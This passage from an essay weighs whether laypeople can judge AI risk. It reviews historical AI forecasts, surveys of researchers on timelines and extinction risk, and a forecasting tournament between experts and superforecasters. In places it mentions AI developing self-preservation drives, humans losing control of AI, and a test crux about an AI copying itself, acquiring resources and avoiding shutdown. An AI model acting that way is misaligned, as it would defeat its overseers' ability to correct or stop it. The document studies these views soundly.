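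Dreyfus disagreed with some famous experts, but others had similar doubts. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another of the Dartmouth four, said that efficient machines for recognising patterns or translating languages might require "a different type of computer than any we have today". He suggested that groups of components in such a machine would work together and no single part would have an easily described job. The mathematician Richard Bellman, also at RAND, answered Simon and Newell with a mock rule for making predictions, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019): "Never make negative predictions."

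A layperson at the time would also have struggled to know that Dreyfus was the outsider to trust. In 1961 Mortimer Taube, a librarian, had published a book arguing that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal mathematics, rules out machine intelligence. As Muehlhauser says, the argument doesn't explain why the theorem wouldn't also rule out intelligent brains. Someone who wanted a sceptical view could have read either author. Muehlhauser thinks he would have found Dreyfus persuasive in 1965, but admits he might have assumed the arguments contained some technical mistake, since the experts weren't impressed. Few experts replied to Dreyfus, and those who did often misrepresented what he had written.

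Dreyfus's success counts against premise 1, that judging AI well depends on specialised knowledge, and against premise 3, that laypeople can't close the gap with experts. But it is a single case, and people remember Dreyfus partly because he was right.

### Ninety-five predictions in a spreadsheet

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives a better picture than a few famous names because it uses 257 predictions about AI. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute gathered them by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of the predictions, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

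Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the stated year if someone said when AI would have a 50% chance of having arrived. If someone gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. These choices matter because someone who expects AI "within about 100 years" can be recorded as predicting it fifty years earlier than someone who expects it "in about 100 years", though the two probably mean much the same.

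Only 15 of the predictions had failed by 2012, and the rest could not yet be marked. Armstrong and Sotala therefore compared how far ahead people placed AI, which is different from how accurate they were. They reported three main results:

- Of 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. So did 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%).
- The 15 failed predictions showed much the same pattern.
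- Experts disagreed enormously, and gaps of fifty years between their predictions were common.

One cynical explanation for the cluster is that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work sound important and far enough away that nobody will catch the mistake during the researcher's career. The collection can't show whether this motive explains the dates. Armstrong and Sotala tested another popular theory, that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The theory failed because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

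They also offered a less cynical explanation for the inaccurate dates. People are fairly good at predicting how long hard work will take, such as finishing a video game, but poor at predicting when somebody will have a new idea. Many forecasters predicted that AI would arrive when computers reached a certain speed, but never defended the underlying assumption that only the hard work remained.

The best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, came from a spreadsheet column that Armstrong and Sotala later agreed they had misread. The column tracked appeals to expert authority, so an expert who gave a detailed argument could be counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts as an expert. Grace found five people in both groups.

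Grace's research group, AI Impacts, had meanwhile cleaned up the collection. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the group removed duplicates, survey results that had been counted as one person's prediction, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI. It also added some missing predictions, for a total of 65. It then sorted the forecasters by occupation and recorded the earliest year by which each had implied that human-level AI was more likely than not to exist.

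Among predictions made since 2000, the median year was 2033 for the 13 researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 2051 for the 16 other AI researchers, 2030 for the six futurists and 2101 for the six others. These groups were small, but a gap of 50 to 70 years between the AI researchers and the six others is hard to reconcile with the claim that expert and non-expert predictions were indistinguishable.

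Part of the original analysis still holds. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by occupation, 54% of those by AGI researchers, 47% of those by futurists and 27% of those by other AI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13% of the rest. The wide disagreement also remains, and it is the more serious problem for premise 2. If two experts place the same event fifty years apart, at least one of them is wrong by 25 years or more.

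The re-analysis can't show which group was more accurate. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives two possible reasons for the gap. AI researchers may know something that outsiders don't, or the people who join a field may already have been the most optimistic about it. If human-level AI arrives in the early 2030s, the AGI researchers' predictions will have been much closer than the outsiders', which would suggest that the researchers knew something outsiders didn't.

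### What the record implies about experts today

Conversable Economist concludes from the example of Simon and Newell that the most expert and imaginative people in a field may be so excited by its advances that they understate the difficulties. This may well have been true of both men, but it is much less clear that it holds for AI experts in general, or for those working now.

The famous forecasts are a biased sample. Some lists, such as *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, include only predictions that were far too optimistic. Forecasters also chose whether to publish a prediction. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications don't predict how fast the field would progress, and he suspects that sceptics had less reason to write down their views. AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar people. About half the surveys gave later dates, typically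 by around a decade, and the rest gave roughly the same dates as the public predictions.

A 1972 poll gives a fairer idea of what ordinary researchers thought. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of the predictions had not yet proved wrong. The 20-to-50-year period ended in 2022, so a majority were too optimistic, but most had expected a longer wait than Simon's twenty years. The poll also covered the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a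 few called it overwhelming.

Only five of the 65 forecasts that Muehlhauser examined came from AI scientists before 1971. These forecasters weren't independent, since Minsky wrote in 1961 that he believed Simon's group shared his view. AI Impacts found that all six pre-1980 predictions in its collection were shorter than the collection's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. The pioneers were therefore probably unusually optimistic, which makes them a poor guide to later researchers.

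The need for funding may explain some of the optimism. In 1982 the AI researcher Patrick Winston recalled that when funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". The same pressure could also lead researchers to play down the harm AI might cause. Powell (2023) studied a 1972 meeting at Lake Como where AI researchers discussed the social effects of their work, predicted dangers and then said it was too early to speculate about them. Powell calls the claim that it was too early disingenuous and attributes it partly to threats to the researchers' funding.

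Nobody was scoring the forecasts, and most were too vague to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that such vagueness is common in old long-range forecasts of all kinds, which rarely state the forecaster's confidence as a number. Simon's "within ten years" might have meant a 60% chance or a 95% chance, and without that number nobody can work out his Brier score or calibration. The mathematician I. J. Good did give ranges. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 1972 to 1989. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. He had moved to a later date as evidence came in, but both ranges were still too early.

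After these early mistakes, experts became much more cautious than Minsky had been in 1967. Muehlhauser found that few of them discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, partly because the early failures had embarrassed the field. Senior researchers warned at a panel in 1984, during a boom in commercial AI, that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter". In 2006 the organisers of a conference for Dartmouth's fiftieth anniversary asked attendees, who included many prominent AI researchers, when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 41% said it would take more than fifty years and another 41% said never.

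Recent forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would soon outperform radiologists was too optimistic, while the speed at which language models improved in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts, according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Outsiders have also been too sceptical. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews admits to having thought that several acquaintances were making a bad bet by devoting their careers to AI, and now says that the bet paid off enormously. Anyone who responded to the errors of the 1960s by adding a few decades to every expert forecast would have made the same mistake.

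Experts' past predictions are a good reason to distrust any AI expert who names a narrow range of dates, because experts repeatedly knew that something was possible without knowing when it would happen. They give much less reason to expect today's experts to be too optimistic. They also can't show whether laypeople would have done better, because AI Impacts' collection contains only three predictions from before 2000 by people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists.

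## Surveys of AI researchers and how widely they disagree

The famous forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s came from the minority of researchers who chose to publish predictions. Surveys reduce this selection bias by asking many researchers the same questions. They also measure how much researchers disagree, and people who give very different answers to the same question can't all be close to the truth. Surveys can't show how accurate researchers are about human-level AI or extinction, because nobody knows the answers yet.

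### Three rounds of the same survey

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with almost identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. A later journal article with the same title, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, also covers the 2022 round, which had 738 respondents from two of the conferences and a response rate of 17%.

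Respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They were asked to consider when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and her colleagues turned each person's answers into a curve of probability over time, then averaged the curves. The dates in the table are the years when the average curve reaches 50%. The last column gives the median probability that such machines, once they exist, will have an "extremely bad" long-run effect on humanity (for example, human extinction).

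| Round | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation | Chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Revising a forecast in response to new evidence is reasonable, but the size of this revision suggests that in 2022 many researchers hadn't foreseen the progress their field was about to make.

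AI Impacts has since run another round, in 2024, and Grace wrote in its *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, early 2026) still treated the 2023 round as the most recent large survey of experts. Smaller, newer exercises give much earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median date of 2030 from participants in its 2025 forecasting survey. Those participants had volunteered for a forecasting exercise, and their question covered only cognitive tasks, so the 17-year difference from 2047 isn't all due to experts changing their minds.

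### Every task or every occupation

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The two dates in the table should therefore be about the same, but they were 69 years apart in 2023 and more than 60 years apart in the other two rounds.

Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave a later date for occupations than for tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about surgeons may have reminded people of difficulties that the phrase "every task" didn't bring to mind. If so, the later date might be better considered, or people might have focused on the hardest case they could think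 of.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. AI Impacts asked a random half of the respondents how likely the milestone was within 10, 20 and 40 years, and asked the other half how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both wordings measure the same probability curve, and the two groups should have held similar views to begin with. But the first group's answers put the 50% point 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away.

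Most respondents probably made up a date on the spot because they had never needed one before. If their views had been stable and well founded, their answers would not have shifted so easily. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI.

### What the 5% refers to

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 reporting that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The survey, by AI Impacts, asked about a broader set of outcomes. Besides a question about "extremely bad" outcomes, each respondent got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". People who expect humanity to survive but permanently lose control of its future would include that outcome in their answer. AI Impacts accepts that literal extinction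 may be only a small part of what respondents had in mind.

The three versions gave these results in 2023:

| What causes extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |

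Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the outcome in the second version can't be more likely than the outcome in the first, yet the median answer to the second was twice as high. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2022 respondents showed the same pattern. Perhaps people find a danger more believable when the question describes how it would come about.

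Still, these answers vary much less than the dates, and every version produced a median of 5% or 10%. AI Impacts argues that somebody who meant "almost impossible", such as one in a million, would probably have entered 0% or 1% rather than 5%.

Respondents disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Citing this survey as evidence that experts think AI is safe, or that they expect it to kill everyone, would be misleading.

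Many of the researchers seem to accept something like the objection that laypeople lack the competence to judge AI risk. When AI Impacts asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". They could still think the risk is real, since people can worry about the wrong danger. But a layperson who gives AI a 5% chance of causing something as bad as extinction agrees with the median researcher.

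### The people who didn't reply

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take part. When Grace posted the results online in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one reader objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey. If only 18% of researchers would give at least a 10% chance of an extinction-level outcome, but they were three times as likely as the others to reply, they would make up 40% of the replies. Another reader made a similar estimate but thought such a large effect implausible, because the invitation described the survey as about progress in AI.

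AI Impacts has some good evidence that the median estimate in its survey, a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment, isn't due to a group of people already worried about AI. It offered participants $50, which brought in people with no particular interest in the subject. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. The most useful check was limited to respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%.

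The check can't rule out every kind of bias, since a person can be inclined to worry about AI without having thought much about it. It also raises a problem for premise 2 of the competence objection, that experts' knowledge makes them much more accurate. The lowest option on the scale was for people who couldn't remember thinking about the subject at all. These respondents' 5% figure didn't come from long study of the risk, though their knowledge of machine learning may have helped.

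Some known biases would make the survey understate the risk that researchers see. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as researchers in general, and they expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Women were about two-thirds as likely to reply and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people contacted.

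### Choosing the experts

An organiser can change a survey's result by inviting different experts. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups and got 170 replies from about 550 people. They asked how likely an existential catastrophe would be if machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The mean answers were:

- 24% among people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence (72 replies);
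- 18% among people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (43 replies);
- 8% among the 100 most-cited AI authors (29 replies);
- 6% among members of the Greek association for AI (26 replies).

The combined figure was 18%, partly because the most worried group was also the largest. Weighting the four groups equally would have given 14%. The two more worried groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised, and they were much more likely to reply. The two less worried groups generally did more technical work on AI, but most people at the general-intelligence conferences did technical work too, so the division isn't simply between engineers and philosophers.

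The groups differed much less about dates, with medians for a 50% chance of such machines ranging only from 2040 to 2050. They disagreed more about what would happen after that. The median respondent from the general-intelligence conferences gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of such machines being built, while the median among the most-cited authors was 50%.

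Results also differ among later surveys of technical researchers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers in which the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, not 5%. They also cite a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, the study of language using computers. In that survey, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed.

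So someone who wants to defer to the experts has to decide which ones, and neither a high citation count nor attendance at a conference on general intelligence is a record of accurate forecasts.

### Tools or agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated the causes of the disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience of machine learning. About two-thirds were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

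Their beliefs fell into two clusters. In one, people saw AI as a tool we can control. They tended to think that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. In the other, people saw advanced AI as an agent we may not be able to control. They tended to expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and they wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe.

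About 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those percentages add up to more than 100, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Both can be true, since a risk can be worth some concern and still be smaller than people claim. The 78% figure therefore doesn't show agreement about how large the risk is.

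Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent agents tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their main goal is. For example, an AI whose only aim is to book flights has a reason to avoid being turned off, because it can't book flights when it's off. AI safety researchers treat this as a basic idea. In the detailed results, 21% of respondents said they knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which overstates how unfamiliar the idea was to respondents.

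People who knew less about AI safety were less worried. For example, 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves) agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those familiar with it. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

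The data only weakly support that suggestion. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The cause may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The sample included at most ten or so safety researchers, but they knew the terms and were by far the most worried, so they may account for a good part of the correlation. People can also have an idea without knowing its name. About half the respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, far more than the 21% who knew the term well.

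Field ran a small experiment on this. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three contained warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions changed only slightly, too little to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. But if ignorance were the main reason for low concern, we might expect a clear explanation from Russell to make a visible difference.

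The response rate was about 10%, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. If so, machine-learning researchers are even less familiar with AI safety than Field found. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about technical subjects such as Markov random fields, a way of modelling the dependencies among many uncertain quantities.

This matters for premise 1, that judging AI risk well depends on specialised knowledge. Most machine-learning researchers aren't taught some of the knowledge that AI safety researchers consider most relevant, and a layperson can learn it quickly. For example, the basic idea of instrumental convergence takes two or three sentences to explain. Knowing it doesn't make anyone a good judge of extinction risk, but a well-read citizen may have thought about the idea more than many people who build AI systems.

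### The 2026 Delphi study

A newer study asked experts who know more about the risks a question whose answer will be known sooner. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in AI and its risks to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. This removes some disagreements that arise only because people read a definition differently.

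The experts estimated the probability that each risk would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance. They gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people, a 21.5% chance. Assuming instead that governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the dangers, the experts still gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance.

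These numbers are not comparable with the 5% for extinction or disempowerment in the AI Impacts survey. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. A $100 billion loss is a much lower bar than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have concentrated on whichever was easiest to imagine.

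The study also warns that its figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Nobody has yet checked this panel's calibration. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion, so the true risk could easily lie outside that range.

If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by the end of 2030 and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks overlap, though. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so the combined probability could be much lower, though not below the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. An expert who gives one risk a 10% chance may not have noticed how quickly the combined probability grows as more risks are added.

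Researchers will be able to compare this survey's forecasts with events in a few years, unlike the forecasts in the surveys about extinction. They will still have to decide whether AI caused any catastrophe that occurs, which may be hard for something like a financial crash.

### How disagreement limits accuracy

AI Impacts concedes that experts' answers vary so much that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average, though their combined judgement could still be good. Simple algebra shows why both can be true.

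Take any group of forecasts for one event. Call each forecast p, the group's mean m, and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each person's squared error can be split up like this:

(p − o)² = (p − m)² + 2(p − m)(m − o) + (m − o)²

When we average over the whole group, the middle term disappears, because the forecasts above the mean exactly balance those below it. What remains is:

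average individual squared error = squared error of the group mean + variance of the forecasts

Suppose five experts give an event probabilities of 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 90%. Their mean is 27.2% and the variance is 0.109. The experts' average Brier score (their average squared error, where lower is better) equals the squared error of the group mean plus this variance, so it can't be below 0.109. If the event doesn't happen, the group mean scores 0.074 and the experts average 0.183. If it does happen, the group mean scores 0.530 and the experts average 0.639.

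In the real survey, answers to the question about future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so the variance was about 0.053. The same calculation applies here, and it also holds with the true probability in place of the outcome. Whatever that probability is, the researchers' typical error (the square root of their average squared error) must be at least 23 points, which is large compared with the median answer of 5%.

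Some of that variance may come from people reading the question differently, and better definitions would reduce it. But Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk.

A few people can also make a group's average score poor. If the event in the example doesn't happen, the expert who said 90% accounts for almost nine-tenths of the group's total squared error, while the three who gave the lowest probabilities all score 0.01 or better. So some experts may be excellent judges even when the group disagrees widely, but the surveys provide no way to tell which.

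It also doesn't show that laypeople would do better, since the algebra applies to them too and they may disagree with one another even more. But it does show that a layperson can beat the average expert by copying the group's mean. In the example, someone who knew nothing about the subject and said 27.2% would have a Brier score 0.109 lower than the experts' average, whether or not the event happened. This counts against the part of premise 3 that says laypeople can't close the gap by listening to experts and weighing what they say. It isn't a reason to ignore experts, because the mean is calculated from their forecasts.

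Averaging works best when people make different mistakes that cancel out. It can't remove a mistake they all share, and AI researchers may share some because they attend the same conferences and read many of the same papers. It also can't remove the effect of a question's wording, because everyone who answers that version is exposed to it. The 2047 and 2116 dates are both averages over hundreds of researchers. If they refer to the same event, at least one is wrong by more than 34 years, and a layperson who wants to copy the experts still has to choose between them.

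## The 2022 tournament: experts and superforecasters on extinction

The researchers in AI Impacts' surveys gave their probabilities once and never had to defend them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helps run, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts and superforecasters spent four months estimating the chance of human extinction and trying to change one another's minds. Superforecasters usually have no professional knowledge of AI, so the tournament gives some idea of what capable laypeople conclude after arguing with specialists.

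The forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and some participants would probably give different numbers now.

### How the tournament worked

Shortly before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that an ordinary forecasting contest wouldn't work for extinction, because forecasters can't get timely feedback and it is hard to find short-run events that are informative about it. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, later described their solution in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

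The organisers recruited 169 people: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts worked at universities, companies and think tanks on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. About 500 people had applied, and research assistants checked their backgrounds to decide who counted as an expert in which field. AI specialists were the largest group of experts because AI had the most questions.

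Everyone estimated how likely AI, nuclear war and other dangers were to cause a catastrophe or human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Participants also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. They went through four stages:

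1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which argued and revised again.
4. Each team read other teams' forecasts and made final changes.

At every stage people wrote down their reasons, and by the end they had produced more than five million words.

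The organisers wanted to pay people for being right. For short-run questions they set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule, which is a rule that rewards people most for stating what they really believe. The Brier score is one example. If someone believes an event has probability q but states p, the score they should expect (lower is better) is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

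Nothing they say affects the last term, so they do best by making the first one zero, which means stating p = q.

That doesn't work for forecasts about 2100, because nobody will wait that long for a bonus. The rule also gives forecasters very little reason to be careful about rare events. Someone who believes the probability is 50% but reports 60% worsens their expected score by 0.01, while someone who believes it is 0.38% but reports 3% worsens theirs by only 0.0007.

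For the long-run questions, the organisers therefore paid people to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The idea is that if you expect a group to be well informed, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the truth yourself. Karger and his colleagues had tested this on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that resolved soon. People paid to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than people who got no reward. But the tournament's headline figures are participants' own beliefs about the long run, and they were not paid for these.

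There were also prizes for persuasion. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners got cash.

### What the two groups predicted

The table gives each group's median probability by 2100. In the first two rows, "experts" means everyone in the expert group. In the other rows, it means specialists in that row's danger.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
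|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about 0.004% |

AI specialists' estimate of the extinction risk from AI was more than five times nuclear specialists' estimate of the extinction risk from nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the ratios are nearly the same. AI specialists' estimate for AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and nuclear specialists' estimate for nuclear war was about seven times. So AI specialists don't seem unusually alarmist, at least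 compared with people who study other extinction risks.

Experts also don't exaggerate every danger, since they and the superforecasters agreed about natural causes. Geologists and astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so both groups could start from that record, but no such record exists for AI.

The medians hide large disagreements within each group. Most of the AI specialists' estimates for extinction from AI ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. The highest estimate among superforecasters was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, and several superforecasters said exactly zero. The 15 general existential-risk researchers agreed most closely, but their estimates still differed by a factor of ten or more.

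The groups were much closer on what AI would be able to do. The AI specialists' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038 and 2050 respectively. But the specialists gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what would happen once capable AI existed. Machine-learning researchers have no obvious advantage on questions like whether people would use risky systems and whether governments would step in.

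### Why four months of argument changed so little

Before the discussions began, the median AI specialist gave a 6% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had narrowed from 5.5 to about 2.6 percentage points, but the specialists' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

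Even this modest change may not have come from persuasion. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the change may partly reflect which experts stayed. Karger also thinks the experts may have become less worried because AI safety was getting more attention in the news.

One explanation for the lack of convergence is that the debate wasn't very good. Karger read the exchanges as they happened and told Rodriguez and Harris that some were excellent, while others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand." Some went no further than an expert citing the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replying that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement complained that they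 had to argue by typing comments. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details in the meantime.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest another explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They think participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, rather than weighing evidence by the rules of probability, which should have brought their forecasts closer together. They suggest that participants did this more on distant questions, where they would never be shown to be wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

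This is plausible, but the pattern also has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far surpasses human abilities should expect little trouble by 2030 and a great deal by 2100.

People who gave a higher risk for AI usually also gave higher risks for pandemics and nuclear war. This could be partly because they expected AI to help someone make a biological weapon. But it may also reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is, which an argument about AI wouldn't do much to change.

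### Twenty-two people and one question

In July 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. In April and May the institute had already run a smaller project on AI alone, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It asked 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't to work out together why they disagreed.

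The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given low estimates in the tournament. The concerned group were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them are worried about AI.) Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, wrote to each other and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant 31.

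Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year. The concerned group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to new attention from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release, not to anything the sceptics said.

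Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. This is the project's most interesting result for the competence objection. Premise 3 holds that laypeople can't close the gap by listening to experts. The superforecasters didn't close it, but they seem to have understood the experts and remained unconvinced. The two experts among the sceptics had also started out unworried, so the division wasn't simply between people who know about AI and people who don't.

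The participants also searched for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. They said such a finding would raise their estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

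If it didn't happen, the sceptics should drop to roughly 0.09%. A forecast made today should equal the average of the forecasts one might hold later, weighted by how likely each is, and 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% is about 0.1%. Whatever METR found, the sceptics would still be far below 20%.

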